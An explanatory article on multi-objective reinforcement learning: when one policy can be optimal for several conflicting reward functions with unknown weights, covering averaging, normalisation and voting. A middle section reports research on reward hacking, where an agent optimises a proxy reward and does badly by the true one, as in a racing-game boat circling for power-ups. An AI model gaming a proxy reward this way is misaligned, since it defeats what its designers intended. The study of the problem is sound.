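# Whether one policy can be optimal for several conflicting reward functions when their weights are unknown

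## Policies, rewards and weights: what the question asks

Reinforcement learning and planning are branches of artificial intelligence that study how an agent, such as a program or a robot, should make a series of choices to score well over time. A single reward function usually supplies the score, but many real tasks have several. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir that has to provide electricity, irrigation water and protection from floods. Storing more water for the summer's crops raises the risk of a flood. A household robot may have to work without knowing which of two things its owner wants, and two companies may share one machine but want different work from it. In each case the agent has to settle on one way of behaving under conflicting reward functions, often before anyone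 can say how much each reward should count. Whether one way of behaving can be best for all of them depends heavily on what "best for all of them" means.

### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function that scores each step with a number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the battery level, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low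 it can also recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each situation. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a deterministic policy. "When the battery is low, search one time in ten and otherwise recharge" is a stochastic one. Both are stationary because they depend only on the current state. A policy can also depend on the time or on everything that has happened so far.

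The agent's goal, in the formulation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, is to choose the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. For a task with no end that sum can be infinite, so the usual remedy is to multiply a reward that lies $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $r$ is then

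$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. (Textbooks often call this expectation the policy's value and keep "return" for the total of a single run.)

With one reward function, all policies can be ranked by their return, and a classical theorem guarantees that some deterministic, stationary policy is optimal. With two or more reward functions, each policy has a vector of returns, one for each reward, and neither of two vectors such as (8, 3) and (5, 6) is inherently better. Choosing between them requires a scalarisation, a rule that turns each vector into one number. The simplest is the weighted sum $w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2$, where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the returns and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Because returns are sums of rewards, weighting the returns at the end is equivalent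 to weighting the rewards at each step. When the weights are known, the problem therefore reduces to one with a single reward function, which standard methods can solve.

Some researchers accept Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) do not deny that many rewards can in principle be combined into one. They argue that someone must know how to combine them (the scalarisation) at the time of planning, and often nobody does.

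### Why randomised policies make the attainable set convex

The attainable set is the set of all return vectors that the allowed policies can produce. Its shape decides a good deal of what follows, and the way to see the shape is through the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. In the discounted case a visit at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$, and a factor of $1-\gamma$ makes the whole add up to one:

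$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Now group the rewards by where the agent earns them instead of when. Each pair of state and action contributes its reward times its share of the visits, and the return under reward $r_i$ becomes

$$J_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves this identity for discounted and long-run average rewards, up to a constant factor that the paper absorbs into the return. The policy enters only through $d_\pi$ and the reward only through $r_i$, so the return is linear in the occupancy measure. It is generally not linear in the action probabilities, because changing the action in one state also changes which states come later.

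The entries of an occupancy measure $d$ cannot be negative, and the share of visits to each state must equal what starts there plus the discounted flow from other states. These conditions are linear, and the measures that satisfy them form a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point in the polytope is the occupancy measure of some policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)$ divided by the total for that state. The return vector is a linear image of the occupancy measure, and a linear image of a convex polytope is also a convex polytope. The set of attainable return vectors is therefore a convex polytope, as Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) note in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*.

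A simpler way to get convexity is to randomize over policies. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) lets the agent draw one of several policies at random at the start and follow it from then on. The expected returns are then the average of the policies' expected returns, weighted by the probability of drawing each. If one policy earns (8, 3) and another (5, 6), choosing between them with a fair coin earns (6.5, 4.5) in expectation.

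Tossing a coin once at the start to choose a policy differs from tossing one at every visit to a state to choose an action. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives the conversion between the two sets of odds for long-run averages when two deterministic policies differ in a single state. Suppose the first policy spends half its time in that state and the second spends a tenth. To get a return vector halfway between theirs, the agent must take the first policy's action on five out of six visits to the state. Taking it on half the visits would give a different point on the line between the two vectors.

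All this assumes that the policy may randomise. Roijers and colleagues observe that randomising may be inappropriate, even unethical, when the policy chooses a patient's treatment. A finite problem has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their value vectors have gaps between them. Deterministic policies that depend on the time step can fill some of these gaps. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White from 1982, with one state and three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. At a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action earns (10, 10), while alternating between the other two earns about (15.8, 14.2).

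### The running example: two rewards and three actions

A still smaller problem is enough to tell the senses of "optimal" apart. The agent makes one choice and the task ends.

| Action | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | c | c |

Actions A and B each fully satisfy one reward and do nothing for the other. Action C is a compromise, with c equal to 7 in one version of the example and 4 in the other.

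With one state and one step, the occupancy measure is the probability of each action, and the attainable set is the triangle with corners A, B and C. Choosing randomly between A and B gives a point on the edge between them, and a fair coin toss gives the midpoint, (5, 5). C lies beyond that edge when c is 7 and short of it when c is 4. The point (5, 5) is an average over tosses, since each toss yields 10 under one reward and 0 under the other.

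### What a weight can stand for

Three quite different quantities go by the name of weight, and the same table fits all of them.

Suppose a robot has one owner, who wants either reward 1 or reward 2. A weight of 0.6 on reward 1 is then the probability the robot assigns to reward 1 being the true one. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning calculates such probabilities from demonstrations. As *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it, the method assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. It calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each candidate reward function, then multiplies by a prior belief to get a posterior distribution over reward functions.

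This reading assumes that a true reward exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges this assumption. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it argues that if a person's values are incommensurable, there is no "true utility function" to estimate. It also distinguishes doubt about *which* function someone has from doubt about *whether* they have one. If Berlin is right about some person, the robot's 0.6 does not estimate anything.

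If the agent plans a bus network, with short journeys as reward 1 and clean air as reward 2, both rewards are real and the city receives both. The weights measure importance, meaning how much one unit of each reward adds to the total. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the normalised prices per kilo. A market sets those prices, but most goods have no market price, and people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. Weights also do not translate directly into results. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for power may not double a plant's power output.

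Finally, let the agent belong to two owners, one of whom wants reward 1 and the other reward 2. Critch and Russell call the parties on whose behalf an agent acts its principals, and the weights say how far it gives priority to each. A weight is now a bargaining share, which the principals have to settle between them. It also depends on a common scale. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that if one doubles a person's reward function, that person still prefers exactly the same policies, so no amount of watching them could reveal the doubling, and yet the policy that maximises the sum of everyone's rewards may change. They rescale each person's returns to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. That is harmless for their own methods, which are voting rules and use only each person's ranking of policies. For a weighted sum it is a substantive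 decision about how to compare people. (The running example has already made it: both rewards run from 0 to 10.)

The weighted sum is calculated the same way whether the weights represent probabilities, bargaining shares or importance. Critch and Russell use this to treat bargaining shares as probabilities. They imagine that a coin, loaded according to the weights, decides at the outset which principal's problem the agent faces, so the agent's expected payoff equals the weighted sum. White and Kim had done the same for importance weights in 1980, by supposing that only one objective is the true one and that the agent never receives evidence about which. Hayes and colleagues remark that the agent receives no evidence because the true objective does not exist.

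The consequences of action A do differ between the readings. The robot's single owner ends up with 10 or 0, depending on what they wanted all along. The city is certain to get 10 units of fast travel and no clean air. One of the two owners gets everything and the other gets nothing, so the second has good reason to refuse the arrangement. A method that is justified under one reading can therefore be unjustified under another. Hayes and colleagues object on these grounds to treating objectives as players who vote or bargain, because such procedures are meant to balance the interests of separate people and carry no guarantee for one person who cares about several things.

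### When, if ever, the weights become known

"Unknown" also covers several situations, and they call for different preparations.

Sometimes the weights are unknown during planning but become known before the agent has to act. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a transport authority trades off delay against pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. Computing a new plan every morning may be too slow. The authority can instead prepare a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every possible weighting, and pick from it once the day's price is known. A committee that cannot agree on weights can also look through the policies in the set and choose one.

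In other cases the agent can learn the weights while it acts. The standard model is the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant work towards the same reward function but only the human knows what it is. The assistant's policy can depend on what the human does, but not directly on the hidden reward. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), early studies used about ten possible rewards or fewer, while its own environment has roughly $10^{400}$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning rules for both players over $T$ repeated rounds. Their total shortfall, measured against $1-1/e$ (about 63 per cent) of the best achievable result, grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the two first agree on a code that links human actions to assistant policies. In both cases the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Because a single policy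 in this setting can include a plan for finding out what to do, asking for one policy for several rewards is much less demanding than when the agent must act without learning the weights.

Sometimes the agent never learns the weights. It may act only once, or act for people it cannot consult. The principals may never agree on their shares, or there may be no fact about what the weights are. In the running example, the agent must then choose among A, B, C and the lotteries over them without further information.

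### Five senses of "optimal for several rewards"

A policy may be optimal for conflicting rewards in any of these senses:

- It maximises each reward: under every one of the reward functions, no other policy earns a higher return.
- It maximises the average: for some given weights, no other policy has a higher weighted sum of returns.
- It is acceptable ex ante: before the weights are known, whoever holds each reward would agree to it as a rule.
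- It is Pareto-optimal: no other policy matches it on every reward and beats it on at least one.
- It is best in the worst case: no other policy has a higher lowest return or, in another version, a smaller largest regret, where regret is the loss against the best policy for a given reward.

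## When one policy maximises every reward at once

If a policy earns the highest possible return under every reward function, the weights don't matter. It has the highest weighted sum for any weights, nobody has grounds to refuse it in advance, no other policy beats it on any reward, and its regret is zero, so it is optimal in all five senses. Such a policy seldom exists. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider it as the obvious extension of single-reward learning but immediately drop it, because conflicting rewards generally have different best policies. However, two reward functions can differ without conflicting, and there is an exact condition for when they share an optimal policy.

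### Optimal for every weighting

A policy is optimal for every weighting exactly when it is optimal for each reward separately.

Suppose first that a policy $\pi$ is optimal for every weighting. For any reward $i$, one weighting puts all the weight on $i$, so the weighted sum is reward $i$ itself. Therefore $\pi$ is optimal for each reward.

Now suppose that $\pi$ is optimal for each of $k$ rewards. For any other policy $\pi'$ and every $i$, $J_i(\pi) \ge J_i(\pi')$. The weights are non-negative, so multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up gives

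$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i J_i(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i J_i(\pi').$$

Because returns are linear in the reward, the left side is the return of $\pi$ under the weighted sum, and $\pi$ is optimal for that sum.

No policy in the running example maximises both rewards. Under reward 1, action A earns 10, and any lottery that gives another action a positive chance earns less, so A is the only optimum. By the same argument, B is the only optimum for reward 2. A policy optimal for both would have the return vector (10, 10), which lies outside the triangle of attainable returns whether c is 7 or 4.

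The proof also covers weights that are partly known. If a policy is optimal at two weightings, it is optimal at every weighting between them. When c is 7, action C ties with B for the highest weighted sum if reward 1 has a weight of 0.3, and ties with A if the weight is 0.7. C is therefore optimal at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so an agent that knows the weight is in that range can choose C without knowing the exact weight.

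Let $J_i^*$ be the highest return that any policy earns under reward $i$. No policy can have an average return above the average of the $J_i^*$, and a policy reaches that bound only if it earns $J_i^*$ under every reward. A shared optimum therefore exists exactly when the best average return equals the bound, which can be checked by solving the problem once for each reward and once for their unweighted average. In the running example, the bound is 10, but the best average is 7 when c is 7 and 5 when c is 4, so neither case has a shared optimum. When a shared optimum exists, every policy that maximises the average is one.

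### Overlapping sets of optimal actions

The test shows whether rewards conflict, but finding where they conflict requires looking at individual states. Let $Q_i^*(s,a)$ be the return under reward $i$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal actions for reward $i$ in a state are those with the highest $Q_i^*$, and there may be several if they tie.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a set of permitted actions for each state completely describes the optimal policies for a reward function. If each state has a non-empty set of permitted actions, the policies that use only those actions are exactly the optimal policies for a reward function that gives 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. Conversely, all the optimal policies for a given reward have the same $Q^*$, so the permitted actions are the ones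 that maximise it. However, a policy judged only from a fixed starting state can take any action in states it never reaches and still be optimal.

A policy is optimal for several rewards when, in every state it visits, it uses only actions that are optimal for all of them. The rewards must therefore share an optimal action in each of those states, but not in states the policy never visits. Suppose a hospital robot can reach a ward through the main corridor or the kitchen, and one reward favours speed while the other favours quiet. If the corridor is optimal for both, the best way out of the kitchen can differ between them, because the robot never goes there.

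This gives a procedure for finding a shared optimum:

1. Compute the optimal actions for each reward in each state, and keep only the actions that all the rewards have in common.
2. Strike out every state that has no action left.
3. Strike out every action that might lead to a struck-out state, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

A shared optimum exists if the procedure eliminates none of the possible starting states. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are about a trillion deterministic policies, but the procedure only has to examine 80 state-action pairs.

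The procedure works because combining actions from different optimal policies, state by state, gives another optimal policy. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) illustrates this with an example from Abel and colleagues. An agent has the same two actions in each of two states, and the designer wants it to take a different action in each state but doesn't mind which action goes with which state. Two policies do this, but no single reward function can make both optimal without making others optimal. If both are optimal, then action 1 is optimal in each state, so taking action 1 in both states is also optimal.

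Randomising enlarges the attainable set, but it cannot create a shared optimum where no deterministic policy provides one. A stochastic policy that is optimal for all the rewards mixes only actions that are optimal for every one of them, so a deterministic policy that always takes one of those actions does just as well.

With long-run average rewards, combining actions from different optimal policies can produce a policy that is far from optimal. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* shows that the combined policy remains optimal when the process is unichain, which means that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring group of states. For an example that isn't unichain, suppose an agent in either of two rooms earns 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other. Staying in both rooms averages 1. So does leaving either room and staying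 in the other, because one move doesn't change the long-run average. But a policy that leaves both rooms alternates between them forever and earns 0. Discounting removes the problem because even one wasted step then lowers the return.

### How rare agreement is

How often should one expect the sets to overlap? A simple calculation gives a feel for it. Suppose the agent faces $S$ separate one-step choices with $m$ actions each, and $k$ reward functions score every action by independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, so each reward has exactly one best action in each choice, and by symmetry it is equally likely to be any of the $m$. Whatever the first reward's best action is, each of the other $k-1$ rewards agrees with it with probability $1/m$. All of them agree in one choice with probability $m^{-(k-1)}$, and in all $S$ choices with probability

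$$m^{-(k-1)S}.$$

| Actions per choice | Choices | Rewards | Chance of a shared optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | about 1 in a million |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 1 in $10^{100}$ |

Real rewards are rarely independent, and positive correlation greatly raises the chance that one policy maximises them all. Suppose each choice has two actions, and the advantage of the first over the second is normally distributed under each of two rewards, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two advantages. Both rewards then favour the same action in a single choice with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(0.9)/\pi$, or about 86 per cent. They do so in all ten choices about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for independent rewards. Over a hundred choices, the chance still falls to about two in ten million.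 Rewards that compete for the same resource are negatively correlated, so agreement is rarer than in the table.

Ties matter at least as much. Many practical rewards do not depend on most of what an agent does, and a reward that values several actions equally cannot conflict with another reward over the choice between them. If two of the four actions in each choice, picked at random, are optimal for each of two rewards, the rewards share an optimal action five times out of six. The probability of a shared optimum over ten choices is then about 16 per cent, up from one in a million. A single best policy is therefore most likely when the rewards concern different parts of the task. The calculation leaves out the links between successive states, which let a policy avoid some conflicts between rewards and force it into others.

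### Sharing an optimum and agreeing on the order

Two rewards can share an optimal action but rank the other actions differently. Suppose three actions earn 10, 5 and 0 under one reward and 10, 0 and 5 under another. The first action maximises both rewards, but an agent that misses it and takes the second-best action under the first reward gets the worst result under the second.

This is why Skalse and Abate prefer to treat a task as an ordering of all policies instead of a single best one. In robotics, for instance, finding the global optimum is usually infeasible, so a reward also has to correctly rank the imperfect policies a learning algorithm might produce.

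Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this stronger kind of agreement into a definition. Their concern is reward hacking, in which an agent optimises a proxy reward and does badly by the true one. In an often-cited case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups when it should have followed the course. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

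$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set identically, ties included. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return. A trivial reward is unhackable with respect to any other, since it ranks no policy above another. This raises the question of whether two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable without being equivalent. In such a pair, one reward would tie some policies that the other ranks, but the two would never rank policies in opposite orders.

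Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot chooses its rooms deterministically. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true reward. Changing the size of the rewards can also make a proxy hackable. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen's true reward is 3 instead, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen.

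In each of these cases the robot could clean the whole house, which maximises both the proxy and the true reward, so a hackable pair of rewards can share an optimal policy. An unhackable pair always shares one, at least when each reward has an optimal policy. If the two rewards had no optimal policy in common, switching from one reward's optimal policy to the other's would lower the first reward and raise the second, which would make the pair hackable.

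### Why unhackable rewards must be equivalent

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stationary policies, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable are equivalent. In effect, one is a rescaled copy of the other, with $J_2 = aJ_1 + b$ for every policy, where $a$ is positive.

This holds because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. If a policy gives every action a positive probability, slight changes to those probabilities can move its occupancy measure a little way in any direction the polytope allows. The occupancy measures of nearby policies therefore fill a small ball around it. A set of policies is open if it contains such a ball around each of its members.

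Under each reward, the points in the ball with the same return as the centre form a flat slice through the centre. If the slices for rewards 1 and 2 cross at an angle, they cut the ball into four wedges, and in one of these the return is higher than at the centre under reward 1 and lower under reward 2. Any policy in that wedge, paired with the policy at the centre, makes the rewards hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore have the same slice, and they must increase on the same side of it, since otherwise every gain for one would be a loss for the other. Two linear functions that share a slice and a direction of increase rank all points in the ball the same way and, because they are linear, all points in the polytope too.

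The argument needs only one open set of policies, however small. The theorem therefore still applies if we assume that a good learning algorithm would produce only policies that are close to optimal, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

### How finite sets of policies escape

A finite set of policies cannot contain the small ball, so two rewards can be unhackable without being equivalent. For example, three actions might earn 10, 5 and 0 under reward 1, and 10, 0 and 0 under reward 2. These rewards are not equivalent, because the second and third actions earn different amounts only under reward 1. They are still unhackable, because they never rank two actions in opposite ways. Allowing lotteries makes them hackable. A lottery that picks the first action with probability 0.3 and the third otherwise earns 3 under both rewards, while the second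 action earns 5 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2, so the two rewards rank the lottery and the second action in opposite ways.

For any reward function and any suitable finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues construct a second, non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. They gradually change the original reward function into its negative, which would reverse every strict preference between policies. Before any strict preference reverses, at least one becomes a tie. The reward function at the first such tie reverses none of the original's strict preferences.

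Their original statement required only two policies with different visit counts, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this is too weak. With only two policies, every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so two such rewards either agree completely or are opposed. The minor correction is to require that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. The result still covers the deterministic stationary policies of most finite problems, but it is less reassuring in practice because many learning methods search among stochastic policies.

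### What the definition leaves out, and later uses

The definition of hackability is strict because a single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if no algorithm would ever find either one and the difference in return is tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward undervalues doing so. They suggest counting only disagreements above some size $\varepsilon$, or weighting disagreements by how likely they are to arise.

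*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the first suggestion for a related problem, with one reward but two models of how the environment responds: the true one and the agent's approximation. The pair is exploitable if the models rank some two policies in opposite orders. Returns are not linear in the transition probabilities, so the paper uses a different proof, which compares the directions in which a small change to the policy raises the return under each model. Unless these directions coincide, some change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other. The same impossibility therefore holds for open sets of policies, and the 2022 theorem about rewards follows as a special case.

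The paper then bounds the size of the disagreements, and its argument carries over easily to rewards. If two reward functions differ by at most $\eta$ on every step, their returns for any policy differ by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. If they rank two policies in opposite orders, the two gaps in return cannot both exceed this bound, which is 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$. Rewards that are close at every step may therefore be hackable in the strict sense, but only mildly.

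Other work applies the definition to very small sets of policies. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed proxy reward, such as one for traffic control that rewards high average speed and leads self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp. Their method collects preferences between the resulting behaviour and that of a reference policy, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy. Under strong assumptions, including error-free preferences, they prove that once the learned policy stops changing, the repaired reward and the true one are unhackable relative to the set containing only the learned policy and the reference. This guarantees that the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, but the guarantee does not extend to any other policy. By contrast, Skalse and Abate apply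 the theorem for all stationary policies to prove that no single reward can express a strict order of priority between two rewards unless they are trivial, equivalent or exact opposites.

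## What averaging the rewards does

If the rewards have no optimal policy in common, the agent has to trade them off, and the simplest way is to maximise their weighted average. There is a strong argument for this when the weights are probabilities, because planning under uncertainty about the reward is then the same problem as planning for a single known reward, the average, as long as the agent cannot find out which reward is true.

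### The mean-reward identity

Suppose reward $r_i$ is the true one with probability $w_i$. The agent gets no evidence about which it is, so it follows the same policy $\pi$ in every case. Its expected return is

$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;=\; J_{\bar r}(\pi), \qquad \bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i .$$

The first step only changes the order of the sums. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir prove the same result from the fact that returns are linear in the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the result for any probability distribution over reward functions.

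Averaging the rewards greatly reduces computation, because an agent that infers rewards from demonstrations may have millions of candidate reward functions but has to plan only once. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm samples reward functions from the posterior distribution, takes their mean and finds an optimal policy for that mean.

The mean can differ from the most likely reward. Suppose reward 1 has probability 0.6 in the running example with c = 7. An agent that plans for the most likely reward takes A and earns 6 on average, while one that plans for the mean takes C and earns 7. Ramachandran and Amir add that the most likely reward is a poor summary when the posterior has several peaks.

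Maximising the average also minimises expected regret, because the best possible return under each reward does not depend on what the agent does. Ramachandran and Amir measure the loss from every starting state, combine the losses with any $p$-norm, and conclude that the mean reward always gives the best policy. Their conclusion is right for the sum of the losses ($p=1$) but not for the largest loss ($p=\infty$). Suppose there are two starting states and two equally likely rewards. In state 1 the agent must lose either 10 under reward 1 or 11 under reward 2. In state 2 it must lose either 10 under reward 2 or 11 under reward 1. Averaging picks the loss of 10 in both states, so the largest loss is 10 whichever reward is true. If the agent instead accepts the loss of 11 in state 2, the largest loss is 11 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2, so the expected largest loss falls to 5.5.

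The identity rests on several assumptions. The agent must learn nothing about the true reward from what it observes, including any rewards it receives. Which reward is true must also be independent of how the environment works. If reward 1 is more likely to be true when a corridor is blocked, the average reward omits information the agent needs. The agent's objective must be expected return alone, so that a certain 5 is worth the same as an even chance of 10 or 0. All the rewards must also share a scale and a discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) allows different moral theories to discount the future differently. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the relative weight of the theory with the higher factor grows about 117-fold over 50 steps, so no fixed average of the two rewards can replace them.

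### Switching points in the running example

Let $w$ be the weight on reward 1. On average, A earns $10w$, B earns $10(1-w)$ and C earns c whatever the weight is.

| Weight on reward 1 | Best action if c = 7 | Its average return | Best action if c = 4 | Its average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | B | 8 | B | 8 |
| 0.4 | C | 7 | B | 6 |
| 0.5 | C | 7 | A or B | 5 |
| 0.6 | C | 7 | A | 6 |
| 0.8 | A | 8 | A | 8 |

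When c is 7, the compromise has the highest average for every weight between 0.3 and 0.7. When c is 4, it never does, because the better of A and B always averages at least 5. In that case, the best choice switches directly from B to A as the weight rises past 0.5.

The average return of any policy, plotted against $w$, is a straight line from its return under reward 2 (at $w=0$) to its return under reward 1 (at $w=1$). The best achievable average, $V(w)$, is the highest of these lines at each point, and a maximum of straight lines is convex. Each weight has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, and a finite problem has only finitely many such policies, so finitely many lines are enough to form $V$. Its graph is a chain of straight pieces that bends upwards at each corner. When c is 7, the graph falls from 10 to 7, runs flat, then rises back to 10. When c is 4, it is V-shaped,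 with its lowest point at 5.

The best policy changes at the corners, so their positions affect how much reward the agent loses by planning with the wrong weight. If no corner lies between the wrong weight and the right one, the agent still chooses a best policy and loses nothing. If one corner lies between them, the loss is the change of slope at the corner times the distance from the corner to the right weight. With c equal to 4, the slope changes by 20 at the corner. An agent that plans for 0.49 when the right weight is 0.51 takes B and earns 4.9 on average instead of 5.1. One that plans for 0.4 when the right weight is 0.9 earns 1 instead of 9.

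So a small error costs little on average even at a corner, but it can completely change who benefits. If the weights are the shares of two owners, moving from 0.49 to 0.51 takes everything from one owner and gives it to the other. (Whether both owners could accept such a rule before they know the weights is a separate question.)

### Why rescaling a reward changes its weight

If someone multiplies reward 1 by a positive number $k$, the weighted sum becomes $wkJ_1 + (1-w)J_2$. This ranks policies exactly as the original rewards do with a weight on reward 1 of

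$$w' = \frac{kw}{kw + 1 - w}.$$

Doubling reward 1 therefore raises its effective weight from 0.4 to about 0.57. When c is 4, this switches the agent from B to A. Adding a constant to all of a reward's returns doesn't change the agent's choice, because it shifts every policy's score equally.

A weight is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the units of the rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman study this problem for an agent that divides its belief among several moral theories. They call the degree of belief in a theory its credence and treat the theory's scores for actions as a reward function. They warn that measuring one theory in "utils" and another in "micro-utils" gives the second far too much influence. If the second theory has a credence of 0.01, it gets 99.99 per cent of the effective weight.

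One remedy is to rescale every reward to run from 0 to 1, as Alamdari and colleagues do. Another, which Ecoffet and Lehman adopt from moral philosophy, is to divide each reward by its standard deviation across the available actions. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose there are 100 actions, and one reward gives 10 to a single action while another gives 10 to half of them, with 0 for the rest. Both rewards have the same range, so scaling by range leaves their relative weights unchanged. Their standard deviations are about 1 and 5, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the first reward five times as much weight. The range depends only on the highest and lowest values, but the standard deviation also depends on how many near-identical actions the designer lists.

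Both methods are sensitive to options the agent will never take. Ecoffet and Lehman show this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit X people and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. They score each action under a utilitarian theory, in which all harm counts, and a deontological theory, in which only harm the agent causes counts. Diverting the trolley scores −1 under both theories, while doing nothing scores −X under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the deontological one. They then add a "doomsday" action that scores −300 and −10 respectively, making it the worst option under both theories.

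In a single decision with ten people on the track and no doomsday action, both ways of normalising favour diverting the trolley when the credence in utilitarianism exceeds 0.5. Adding the doomsday action raises this threshold to about 0.77 under both, because the catastrophe increases the spread of utilitarian rewards much more than that of deontological ones. Under variance normalisation, adding the action also often made Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents switch from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, though they never chose doomsday. Deleting an action that every theory ranks last could fix this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend the fix to more complicated ones.

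For tasks with many steps, Ecoffet and Lehman compute the variance of each theory's expected future score across actions, assuming that the agent keeps following the compromise policy, and average it over the states that policy visits. The weights and the policy therefore depend on each other. Their algorithm adjusts both together and converged in all their experiments, but they also construct a problem where it cannot. When it converges, the result is an ordinary weighted sum, with each theory's weight equal to its credence divided by its standard deviation.

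### Letting the rewards vote

If no common scale exists, Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence. Their "Nash voting" gives each theory the same budget of votes to spend over an episode, regardless of the size of its numbers. At every step, each theory votes for or against each action, and the agent multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. Training treats each theory as a separate player that learns to spend its votes for its own benefit, and aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own voting.

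In the basic trolley problem, though, the theory with the higher credence always won, whether the trolley threatened two people or many, because each theory had only one decision to vote on and no later one to save votes for. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the theories cast fewer votes on the first if its stakes were low, so the stakes affected the outcome.

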